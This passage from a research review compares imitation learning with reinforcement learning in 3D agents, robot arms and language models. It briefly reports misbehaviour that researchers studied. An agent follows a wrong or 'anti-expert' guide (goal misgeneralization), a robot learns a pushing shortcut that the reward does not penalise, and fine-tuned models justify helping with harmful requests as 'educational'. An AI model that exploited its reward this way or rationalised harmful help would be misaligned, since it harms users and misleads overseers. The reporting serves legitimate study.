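Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, wanted an agent that could watch an expert once and carry on after the expert left, within the same episode. In their task, GoalCycle3D, the agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape with bumpy ground and obstacles. It has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, which it may follow in either direction. It gets 1 point for the first sphere and for each correct one after that, and loses 1 for a wrong one. The landscape, sphere positions and order are new in every episode. A random order is right one time in three with four spheres, and one time in twelve with five. The expert is a scripted bot that knows the order.

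The agent's weights changed only during training. In the tests they were fixed, so anything the agent picked up from an expert had to stay in the activity of its recurrent network. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured this with a score T:

T = ½ · (F − S)/E + ½ · (H − S)/E

E is the expert's score. F is the agent's score when the expert stays for the whole episode, H is its score when the expert leaves halfway, and S is its score when the expert never appears. An agent that ignores the expert has a T of 0. An agent that follows perfectly but can do nothing alone has F = E and H = E/2, so its T is 0.75. An agent that follows perfectly and remembers everything has a T of 1.

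In a flat world with four spheres, training went through four stages. At first the agent moved around and earned little. Then it learned to follow the bot, and T rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the order, and T approached 1. Finally T fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent had learned to try out orders itself and no longer needed the bot. It also became more efficient than the bot, which went through the centre of every sphere although touching the edge was enough.

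Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that agents learned to solve the task independently by first following an expert, since an agent that never met an expert scored nothing. However, the agent they cite trained with five spheres, where a random order is only a quarter as likely to be right as with four. The comparison would be more convincing if both agents had trained with four spheres.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

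The full method adds five things to reinforcement learning: the expert bot, an LSTM memory, an attention loss, expert dropout and a curriculum. The attention loss trains the network to predict where the expert is relative to the agent, which requires the expert's true position during training but not afterwards. Expert dropout makes the bot vanish and reappear at random moments during an episode. The curriculum widens the range of worlds while T is high and narrows it when T drops.

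The researchers left out one of these at a time and trained each version of the agent ten times. Some details in the table come from an earlier report on the project, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022).

| What was missing | Result |
|---|---|
| The expert | The agent avoided the spheres and scored nothing |
| Memory | The agent scored nothing |
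| Attention loss | The agent treated the bot as background and scored nothing |
| Expert dropout | The agent followed the bot but could not continue without it |
| Curriculum, with only the hardest worlds | The agent hardly learned |
| Curriculum, with the full range of worlds from the start | The agent did well on only some tasks |

The result without the attention loss agrees with Ndousse and colleagues' finding that reward and a visible expert were not enough for agents to learn from the expert. Borsa's agents learned without such a loss, but they acted in a small grid world, and most of the tests had no penalty for exploring. Bhoopchand and colleagues suspect that the loss would be unnecessary in a simple enough environment.

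Agents whose expert never disappeared learned to score sooner than agents trained with expert dropout, presumably because they could always follow the expert. But they did not need to remember the order, and they did not learn to.

The curriculum made hard worlds learnable, and it also kept the agent dependent on an expert. It made the worlds harder whenever the agent did well, which kept T between 0.75 and 0.85 during training and stopped the agent from reaching the stage where it could manage alone.

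### Recalling the route, and following a person

To test recall, the researchers ran ten consecutive periods of 900 steps, with the expert present only in the first. The agent trained with the full method kept scoring well for several periods, although its training episodes had lasted only two. An agent trained without dropout failed as soon as the expert left. With five spheres, the number used in training, the full-method agent remembered the order however often the path crossed itself. With six spheres and a tangled path, it followed the expert perfectly but could not remember the whole order.

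The agent had trained only with bots, but it could also follow a person. A member of the research team, who knew the correct order, played each test task alone, and the researchers replayed the recorded movements as a second body in the agent's world. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that T reached 0.85 with four spheres on flat ground. An agent would get this value if it scored nothing alone, matched the person while they were present, and earned points at 40% of their rate after they left. Less accurate following with better recall could give the same figure. T was lower with five spheres. The recordings all came from one team member, so they can't show how well the agent would follow people who move differently.

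The trained agent could learn from an expert in less than an episode, but it took far longer to acquire that ability. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the agent trained for about 100 hours before it began to learn from the bot. One of Ndousse's training runs took 1.5 million episodes. Comparing such an agent with a clone by the number of demonstrations seen in the test would leave out nearly all of the agent's experience.

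### The expert's route or the goal

Every order in GoalCycle3D has an equally good reverse, so reward gives an agent no reason to prefer either direction. Even so, agents trained by reward often come to favour one of several equally good routes. Bhoopchand and colleagues showed their agent one direction in some episodes and the opposite direction in others. Over 1,000 trials, every correct round the agent completed was in the direction the expert had shown in that episode.

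It is not clear whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or only a path across the landscape. The spheres stay in place during an episode, so the agent would behave the same way in either case. The researchers suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the expert leaves, but they did not do so. The agent still recalled the route when up to 30% noise disturbed the expert's movements, but it could have smoothed out the path without learning the order.

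The clearest sign that the agent had not learned the goal was that it followed an expert bot that was wrong. When the bot visited the spheres in an incorrect order, the agent followed it, lost points, and repeated the same order after the bot had left. The agent also kept following when the bot switched to an incorrect order halfway through the episode, even though the agent had already earned points with the correct one.

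Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested the same agent with an "anti-expert" that always chose a bad order. The agent did far worse than one that moved at random. Random movement usually earns a total reward of 0 or 1, while the agent skilfully crossed difficult ground to reach one wrong sphere after another. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the problem. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and lost much less reward.

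The reward was correct throughout training, but the training expert was always right. "Follow the expert" and "visit the spheres in the rewarded order" therefore led to the same actions, and nothing in training favoured the second rule. The fruit test supports this explanation, because Borsa's learner did the opposite of its teacher when training had rewarded that. Both research teams at DeepMind recommend training with a wider range of partners, including bad ones, so the agent learns when to trust them. They did not test this on the GoalCycle3D agent. Another useful test would be to pair an anti-expert with the agent from the flat four-sphere world, which had learned to try out orders and use the results.

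### Learning to ask for help

*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) is a set of grid-world tasks inspired by developmental psychology. Its agent may have to ask for help first, whereas the agent in GoalCycle3D only had to look at the expert. The agent earned a reward for eating an apple, which it could reach only by using the right one of two objects, such as boxes or levers. Using the wrong one put the apple out of reach. In the hardest version, the agent had to make eye contact with a scripted partner and say "Help, please". The partner then guided it with words from "Cold" to "Hot" as it got closer to the right object.

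A plain reinforcement learner that trained only on the hardest version of the task never solved it. Other agents solved it after starting with a mixture of easier and harder versions, some of which required no eye contact or no request, and then training only on the hardest once they did well. They learned faster if the partner fetched the apple for them in some of the early tasks. This is social scaffolding, as in the counting experiments, though here the partner made the task easier instead of demonstrating it.

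In a related experiment, even without scaffolding, an agent learned the same opening of eye contact and a request when it received a small bonus for encountering new words. The bonus gave it a reason to talk to the partner before it had learned that talking led to apples.

The agents' learning from a partner was tied to the objects they had practised with. In one experiment, the partner pointed at the right object, and agents trained with five kinds of object succeeded 95.2% of the time. They had also practised opening a single door with no partner present, but they did not combine this skill with following a pointing gesture. When the partner pointed at one of two doors, they succeeded only 45.2% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

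Imitation failed in a similar way. The partner showed how to use an object, ate the apple and put everything back as it had been, but the agents could not learn from this how to use an object that was new to them. In another experiment, a two-player task, agents practised receiving a marble that the partner pushed across. This did not help them learn to push it themselves, although they had watched the partner do it throughout training.

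An agent can follow an expert through an unfamiliar maze using the steering it has already learned, but a new object may require actions that it has never linked to what it sees a partner do. That could explain why following transferred but imitation did not. Variety may also matter, since GoalCycle3D kept generating new worlds while the pointing experiment had five kinds of object. However, the SocialAI agents trained with an exploration bonus rather than a loss for predicting or locating their partner. Ndousse's and Bhoopchand's agents did not learn to use an expert without an auxiliary loss, so the SocialAI experiments would need to add one before their failures could be evidence against learning to imitate from reward.

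## Robot arms that copy people and then practise

The GoalCycle3D agent practised in a simulator, where failed attempts used only computing time. A real robot arm moves in real time and can break things, and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. Most robot developers therefore start with imitation and add practice later.

### How current robot policies work

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces their rise to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text, then train it by behavioural cloning on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", and predicts the operator's next movement.

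OpenVLA, an open model of this type, divides the range of each movement command into 256 steps and treats each step as a word. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* that the model can then learn to move by predicting the next word, as a language model does. In the last stage of training, the robot attempts tasks itself, often in simulation, and reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more likely.

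Starting with reward instead would be slow, because an untrained arm would hardly ever succeed. QT-Opt, an early system that learned to grasp by reinforcement, used over 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). At ten seconds per grasp, one arm would need 67 days without a break. Practice can be risky even after imitation, so *PF-RL* (2026) had people step in to make it safer and more efficient. All the VLAs below had copied demonstrations before they practised, so their results don't show what reinforcement alone can achieve.

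### One demonstration per task

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested how few demonstrations a robot needs before it can learn from practice. They used a version of OpenVLA and four sets of ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. After training on the demonstrations, the model practised with GRPO, making eight attempts at each starting scene. The reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. GRPO relies on differences in reward within each group of attempts, so the researchers discarded groups in which all eight had the same result.

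| Demonstrations per task | All four groups, copying only | All four groups, after practice | Longest tasks, copying only | Longest tasks, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 96.9% | 17.3% | 91.7% |
| 50 | 91.0% | 99.1% | 86.5% | 98.5% |

One demonstration per task followed by practice gave better results than 50 demonstrations without practice. That saves a lot of human work, but the robot didn't necessarily need less experience overall, because it made many attempts in a simulator that could judge each one automatically.

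In RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, practice raised average success on twelve tasks from 38.3% to 68.8%. It also helped on real arms, even though the models had trained only in simulation. Over four tasks with 50 trials each, success rose from 17.5% to 38.5%, so some of what the model had learned in practice carried over. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects the field to settle on large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. The method does not work equally well everywhere. In *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), SimpleVLA-RL did poorly at folding a shirt, and its training was sometimes unstable.

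### From grasping to pushing

In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed the arm grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down. After practice, the model pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push in a task where it had to place one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut". They illustrate it with pictures but do not count how often pushing replaced grasping.

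The sorting agents that outperformed quicksort were penalised for every step, but here a successful push and a successful grasp both received a reward of 1. Li and colleagues say that this equal reward left the model free to discover pushing, but that doesn't explain why the model came to favour it. There are two possible explanations, though nobody tested either. Pushing may have succeeded more often, since the arm can't drop an object it never lifts. The training formula also divides each attempt's update by the number of actions, so the first move of a 100-step success counts twice as much as the first move of a 200-step success, which would favour pushing if it took fewer steps.

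The researchers had made it easier for the model to leave the demonstrated method by increasing the randomness of its actions during practice and removing the usual penalty for straying from the clone. Whether the new method is better depends on what people want. If the can were open and full, pushing it and spilling the contents would earn the same reward as lifting it carefully, unless the program also checked for spills.

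### How much skill practice needs to start from

Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations on five RoboTwin tasks. The table gives success rates before and after practice.

| Demonstrations per task | Average of five tasks | Moving a can to a pot | Picking up two bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% → 25.4% | 9.4% → 51.6% | 1.2% → 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% → 50.4% | 28.1% → 61.2% | 29.7% → 68.3% |

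The model never succeeded without demonstrations of these tasks, so every attempt earned a reward of 0 and gave it nothing to learn from. At a success rate of 1.2%, about one in eleven groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, and at 9.4%, more than half would.

Li and colleagues conclude that practice has little effect below some threshold of skill, but their results don't identify a single threshold. With 100 demonstrations, practice raised the model's success rate at placing a phone on a stand only from 10.1% to 18.8%, although the model improved far more at moving a can from a slightly lower starting rate.

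The threshold probably also depends on the reward. Liu and colleagues found that OpenVLA did poorly on their simulated task at first, but practice eventually brought it to about the same level with or without 140 demonstrations of the task. The demonstrations roughly halved the number of steps it needed. The reward included 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object, so the model could start to improve before it had completed the whole task.

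### Which changes practice prepares a robot for

Liu and colleagues then directly compared copying and practice on the task of picking up an object and putting it on a plate. One version of OpenVLA trained on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that calculates arm movements. Using more demonstrations, up to 64,000, brought no clear improvement. Another version trained on the 140 demonstrations and then practised with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Both versions trained with 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varied positions.

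The practised version did better in every test, but it also did better under training conditions. The last two columns therefore show each version's test success rate as a share of its success rate under training conditions.

| Test condition | Copying, success | Practice, success | Copying, share kept | Practice, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
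| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong texture over objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 71% | 67% |
| Strong noise over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| New wording | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| New receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% | 79% | 80% |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
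| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

Practice did not consistently make the policy more robust to changes in the scene's appearance. It helped with new objects and new wording, but hardly with new receptacles. It helped most when the arm or the object was in an unexpected position.

The clone often carried on after missing the object, a case of compounding error that probably arose because the demonstrations never showed a missed grasp. The practising arm missed often and learned to try again, and its movements covered a wider area and more hand angles. But a clone could also have learned to recover if the motion planner had corrected the clone's own attempts, as in DAgger. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the effects of the reward from those of experiencing the arm's own mistakes. The experiment also tested only one kind of task in simulation,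 with a planner as the teacher. Human operators sometimes fumble and recover, so their recordings might teach a clone more about how to do so.

In a related test on LIBERO, Li and colleagues trained on nine tasks and tested on a tenth. Further copying often reduced success on the tenth task, sometimes to zero, while practice improved it in all nine cases they plotted. In one, the success rate rose from 43.3% to 71.8%. However, the starting model had apparently copied one demonstration of each of the ten tasks, including the tenth, so the test may measure how well each method preserves a skill more than whether it creates a new one.

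Results on LIBERO were less encouraging in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), where a standard VLA practised on the same instructions and scenes as in its demonstrations. In every test with a swapped scene or a changed task, its success rate stayed within four percentage points of where it was before practice. Changing the imitation data helped more, and most of that gain remained after later practice. Liu's agent had practised with many objects and table surfaces, which may explain why it coped better with change. If so, a robot that practises in a narrow set of scenes can become more reliable there without learning to handle others.

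### Coffee, laundry and cardboard boxes

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has tested practice on longer tasks with real robots. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then had it practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. People judged whether each attempt succeeded, and an operator sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

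RECAP turns reinforcement learning into a form of labelled imitation. A second network estimates how many steps remain until success. If the estimate is 600 and falls to 500 after 50 steps, the robot has saved 50 steps. If it has instead risen to 700 because the shirt slipped, the robot has lost 150. This gain or loss is called the advantage. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold for the task are labelled "positive" and the others "negative". The policy trains on all of them, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the label is set to "positive" so that the policy produces the better behaviour. Failed attempts stay in the training data as examples of "negative" behaviour.

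Practice more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items that the robot completed per hour, and roughly halved its failures on them. A policy trained only to copy its teachers is not rewarded for working faster than they do, but the reward used in practice subtracts one point per step, so finishing sooner scores higher. More data alone does not explain the improvement, because two other reinforcement-learning methods achieved much less with the same robot data in a test of folding T-shirts and shorts.

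RECAP always treats an operator's corrections as positive, but Amin and colleagues think they mainly help with large mistakes and with finding solutions the robot would not try. Taking control interrupts the task, and an operator can hardly demonstrate small gains in speed. Two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt so that the collar faced up, and at first it often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

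The system still needs people to judge its attempts and reset the scene. It also mostly tries small variations on what it already does, which works only if the policy it learned by copying people is already reasonably good.

### Faster and more independent practice in 2026

Some robots can now improve with very little practice. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a small network learned to adjust the actions of a large vision-language-action model. With at most ten minutes of robot data, average success rose from 42% to 97%, and nobody intervened during training. Earlier methods often took longer. According to *VLA-Precision* (2026), RL-100 averaged 12.1 hours of robot time per task, while HIL-SERL reached near-perfect success in 1 to 2.5 hours with human help. The tasks and starting models differ too much to rank the methods by these times.

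The robot in *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) needs less supervision. A vision-language model uses the scene left by the last attempt to select a feasible task that the robot often fails, then evaluates the result from images taken before and after the new attempt. Success on eight real tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one run, the robot made 456 attempts within six hours, and people restored the scene 30 times.

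A learned world model can also provide the feedback. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports an increase from 43.4% to 75.1% on four real tasks when a policy learned to match its actions to the visual outcomes it had predicted.

### What a clone and a planner can learn from the same number of attempts

A robot could also learn what its actions do and then plan, without copying an expert. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, analysed how well this approach handles many tasks in the same world. The imitation learner sees an expert's actions but no rewards, while the model-based learner, which never sees an expert, chooses its own actions, observes what follows, and plans with the model it has learned.

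With 1,000 attempts spread over 100 tasks, the imitation learner gets ten demonstrations per task, and each shows what to do in that task only. The planner can use all 1,000 attempts for every task, because objects move the same way whatever the goal. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the planner's error that does not grow with the number of tasks, whereas any imitation learner's average error must grow with that number in some worlds.

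This result assumes that the planner can tell how good an outcome is in each task, including new ones. If it has to learn a separate reward for every task, it loses its advantage. The planner's guarantee also improves more slowly with data. Four times as many attempts halve its error bound, while the corresponding bound for imitation falls to a quarter. The advantage therefore appears only with enough tasks, at least on the order of

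H⁴ · |S| · |A| / ε

where H is the number of steps per task, |S| the number of situations, |A| the number of actions and ε the error allowed. With ten steps, 100 situations, four actions and an error of 0.1, this comes to 40 million tasks, ignoring constants. These are worst-case bounds, so planning may pay off much sooner in practice.

A second theorem covers tasks that vary continuously, where the best action can switch back and forth many times as the goal changes, even when the rules for movement and reward stay simple. A policy has to represent all those switches, while a planner works out the best action when needed. Viano's interactive learner benefited from a similar difference, since a value function can be simpler than the policy derived from it.

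Zhang and colleagues also built such a planner. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash proposes a movement, a world model predicts a video of the result, and Gemini uses the video to correct the plan. They compared the planner with π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, and with a version that had no world model.

| Method | Familiar tasks combined | New layouts | New tasks | New tasks on a real arm |
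|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Planner without world model | 42.0% | 37.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| World Action Planner | 72.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 65.0% |

When a test combined two familiar tasks, VLAs often finished the first and then stopped, because no demonstration showed how to get from the end of one to the start of the other. In new layouts, they often reached for the place where the object had been during training.

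About half of the planner's lead over π0.5 on combined tasks came from Gemini and the other parts of the system that work without a world model. In the tests of combined tasks and new layouts, the planner also used a small cloned policy for grasping, so it was not a pure planner like the one in the theorems. For the simulated new tasks, the planner had no expert demonstrations, and the researchers trained its world model and π0.5 on the same 50 exploratory attempts. A world model can learn what a movement does even from a failed attempt, but a clone learns to repeat the failed movement. A comparison closer to the theorems would give π0.5 the same number of expert demonstrations of each new task.

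## Language models trained on worked examples or on rewarded attempts

OpenVLA learned from text and images before it learned to move a robot arm. A language model that only writes is also an agent, whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A long solution to a mathematics problem takes thousands of actions. Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples is behavioural cloning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program usually checks only the final result.

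Both methods start from a model already trained extensively by imitation. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token of text, mostly written by people, with the same loss as cloning. The experiments below therefore compare two ways of continuing training after imitation, and none tests reinforcement alone.

### A card game and a city walk with changed rules

The best-known comparison is by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model for text and images, on two tasks and then changed the tasks' rules.

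In the card game, the model has to make 24 from four cards, using each once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as the prompt stated. With a king, a 6, a 4 and a 2, the training rule allows 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 = 24. Under the test rule the model needs a different formula, such as 13 × 2 − 6 + 4.

In the navigation task, the model followed directions through real streets. During training it used compass directions such as "north", and in the test it had to use words such as "left" and "slightly right". Each task had a text version and a picture version. The researchers also tested the picture versions with the training rules but a new appearance, using red cards instead of black ones and cities around the world instead of New York.

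The table gives success rates in the changed conditions, except for the new direction words, where it gives the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Change in the test | Before | After more fine-tuning | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face cards worth 11–13, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Face cards worth 11–13, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
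| New direction words, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards, pictures | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities, pictures | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Chu and colleagues published scores for the training rules only as curves. Fine-tuning worked well under those rules except on pictures of cards, where none of the settings they tried kept improving beyond about 30%. The test in new cities had only 18 routes, so 77.8% is 14 routes and 16.7% is three.

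Both kinds of training used the same amount of computation and started from the same model, which had already learned from some worked examples. Without this first fine-tuning, every attempt at reinforcement learning in the card game failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program could not extract a formula to reward. Reinforcement learning also failed when it started from a model that had trained on examples for too long and got less than 1% of steps right with the new direction words.

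Reward raised the card scores under the new rule by only three or four points. Fine-tuning lowered scores by more than that, especially in navigation, where the starting model already handled the new direction words well and lost that ability after fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning can destroy existing skills than that models learn new ones from reward.

In the card game, the reward-trained model could also make up to five attempts, and the checking program reported what was wrong after each failure. Reward training improved the score under the new rule by 0.48 points with a single attempt and by 5.99 points with ten. Chu and colleagues tried fine-tuning on examples that included errors and the program's feedback, but the score under the new rule still fell. They concluded that fine-tuning itself, not its data, caused the drop.

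### Varied prompts and written reasoning

A score of 1.3% is lower than picking directions at random would give. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a likely reason. They fine-tuned two smaller models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training examples always used the names "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves. When the prompt used other names, such as 1 to 4, the fine-tuned models scored zero.

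The researchers then kept the new names in the prompt but let the program accept the old ones. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it could still solve the puzzle but was answering "up" where the prompt required "1". All its training examples had contained the same instructions, so it could reach a low loss while ignoring them. The GoalCycle3D agent that followed a wrong expert had a similar problem, because following the expert had always worked in its training.

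Lin and colleagues varied the names of the moves and the values of the face cards in the examples, and added written reasoning before each answer. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Moves renamed with random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, as trained | Face cards worth 11–13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% | 0% |
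| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% | 78% | 7% | 1% |
| Reasoning and answers | 100% | 22% | 28% | 95% | 86% | 26% |
| Reasoning and answers, varied prompts | 100% | 100% | 40% | 96% | 89% | 29% |
| Reward, after brief fine-tuning | 90% | 55% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but helped little with Chu's changed card rule, which requires arithmetic with numbers the model had not practised. Written reasoning raised the score on that rule from 6% to 86%. With both additions, fine-tuning beat reward training on every test in the table. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave similar results except with five cards, where reward training scored 37% and fine-tuning 23%.

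These results refute the idea that fine-tuning on examples can only teach a model to memorise. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning works better than training on reward. Lin and colleagues report no reward-trained model that was given varied prompts in training, though these might have helped it too. In Sokoban, the reward-trained Llama model reached only 43% even under the training conditions, so it had hardly learned the task it was supposed to generalise from.

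The reasoning in the examples also came from a model trained by reward on the same two tasks. For each question, the researchers collected 16 of its answers and kept the correct ones. The fine-tuned models therefore copied a teacher that had learned by trial and error, and the comparison does not count the training that teacher needed.

### Scores that fall before they rise

The length of training also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning and tested them on other subjects. A larger model had written the solutions, and a program removed those with wrong answers.

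After one pass through the examples, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but had improved little on some other tests and had become worse at following instructions. This matched earlier reports that fine-tuning does not transfer. The researchers then continued for eight passes. On many tests, the score first dropped, then recovered and ended above its starting point. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems, although the examples contained only mathematics.

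Early in training, the model's answers became very long and kept returning to unproductive approaches. Later they became shorter and more accurate. Ren and colleagues infer that a model first picks up the style of careful reasoning and only later learns to use such reasoning. The smallest model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, kept writing long answers and gained little or nothing on any test.

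Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones when the number of updates and the batch size stayed the same. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. This suggests that training in some studies stopped before the models had learned all they could from the examples.

The quality of the examples mattered even more. After training on short solutions written by people, some with missing steps, the model scored 38.4% on science and 20.4% on programming, both lower than before training. Training on long reasoning about a simple number game improved both scores and raised accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 14.7% to 41.7%. The game teaches hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model had probably learned habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake.

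The same habits had a drawback. Models trained on long reasoning often justified helping with harmful requests, for example by calling the answer educational. Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses, compared with 31.0% when the training examples contained only the final solutions and 6.3% before training. Both training sets used the same mathematics problems and solutions, so the long reasoning is the likely cause.

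*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports the opposite pattern, in which performance outside the training conditions peaked early in fine-tuning and then declined. Later reward training recovered some of the lost performance but did not take the model much further. Ren and colleagues used newer base models and long reasoning, either of which could explain the difference. Longer fine-tuning therefore does not always improve performance outside the training conditions.

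Ren and colleagues also ran a limited comparison of fine-tuning and GRPO, using the same base model, questions, batch size and number of updates. Fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. But the total computation differed, and they warn that GRPO's results depend heavily on the choice of reward.

### Matching the number of correct attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model usually attempts each question several times, while a fine-tuning data set often has only one solution per question. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of questions from other areas. Reward training, with eight attempts per question, raised its average score on these sets from 33.8 to 43.8.

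They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of different sizes. With one correct solution per question, about 15,000 in all, it did worse than the reward-trained model. With as many correct solutions to each question as the reward-trained model had found during training, about 39,000 in all, it did almost as well. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the reward-trained model's total, made it do equally well. The incorrect attempts may have helped because many of their steps were still right.

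Models learned more from the reward-trained model's solutions than from those of Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. The best full-size data set drew 90% of its solutions from the reward-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and a model fine-tuned on it generalised better than the reward-trained model. With a newer base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, this advantage almost vanished (42.6 for the best mixture and 42.5 for reward training).

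Hou and colleagues suggest that larger data sets help because they include rare methods. They had a language model label the solutions and found 138 methods, most of them uncommon. Models that trained on more solutions per question used the rare methods more often on new subjects and solved more questions with them. They also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that reward training learns all correct answers equally well, while fine-tuning learns those that are rare in its examples less well. But the proof covers only a single training step from an even start, so it leaves out the feedback over repeated steps that makes one of several good routes dominate, as in the fork with four doors.

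Some of the measured gap may reflect the format of the answers more than the reasoning. MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve tests, has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The model that learned from one Qwen3-14B solution per question scored 1.1% on it, far below chance, while the reward-trained model scored 45.7%. Most of the first model's output probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. This test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' averages.

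### What remains of the original claim

Chu's result holds for the kind of examples used in that study. A model trained on bare answers to prompts with fixed instructions can lose the ability to follow other instructions, while reward training from the same starting point may preserve or improve it. But varied prompts, written reasoning, more solutions or longer training can each remove much of the gap between the two methods, so the broader claim that fine-tuning on examples leads to memorisation and reward training leads to generalisation does not hold.

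Reward training still has the advantage of producing much of this material itself. The model writes many solutions to each question, and the checker sorts them. GRPO learns only from questions with mixed results, so it concentrates on questions of medium difficulty. Hou and colleagues cite *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, for the view that this automatic selection explains part of reward's advantage. The study proposes filtering fine-tuning data to close the gap.

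Reward has also outperformed fine-tuning in some newer comparisons. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models on questions about what a character in a story believes. Reward scored 95% on such questions and fine-tuning scored 93%. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, which neither model had been trained on, reward scored 74% and fine-tuning about 65%.

Researchers also still disagree about what fine-tuning teaches. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. The model can't have learned correct mathematics from them, so they must mainly have led it to use abilities it already had.

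### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the return of worked examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek took straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, deliberately leaving out worked examples. The company's researchers suspected that human solutions would limit what a model could discover, partly because people seldom write down how they check their work or recover from a wrong approach. A program rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers to mathematics, programming and logic problems, and for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

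At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers overall. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer. During training, its reasoning also got longer, and it more often checked its work and tried other approaches. Training did not reward these habits directly, but they presumably led to more correct answers.

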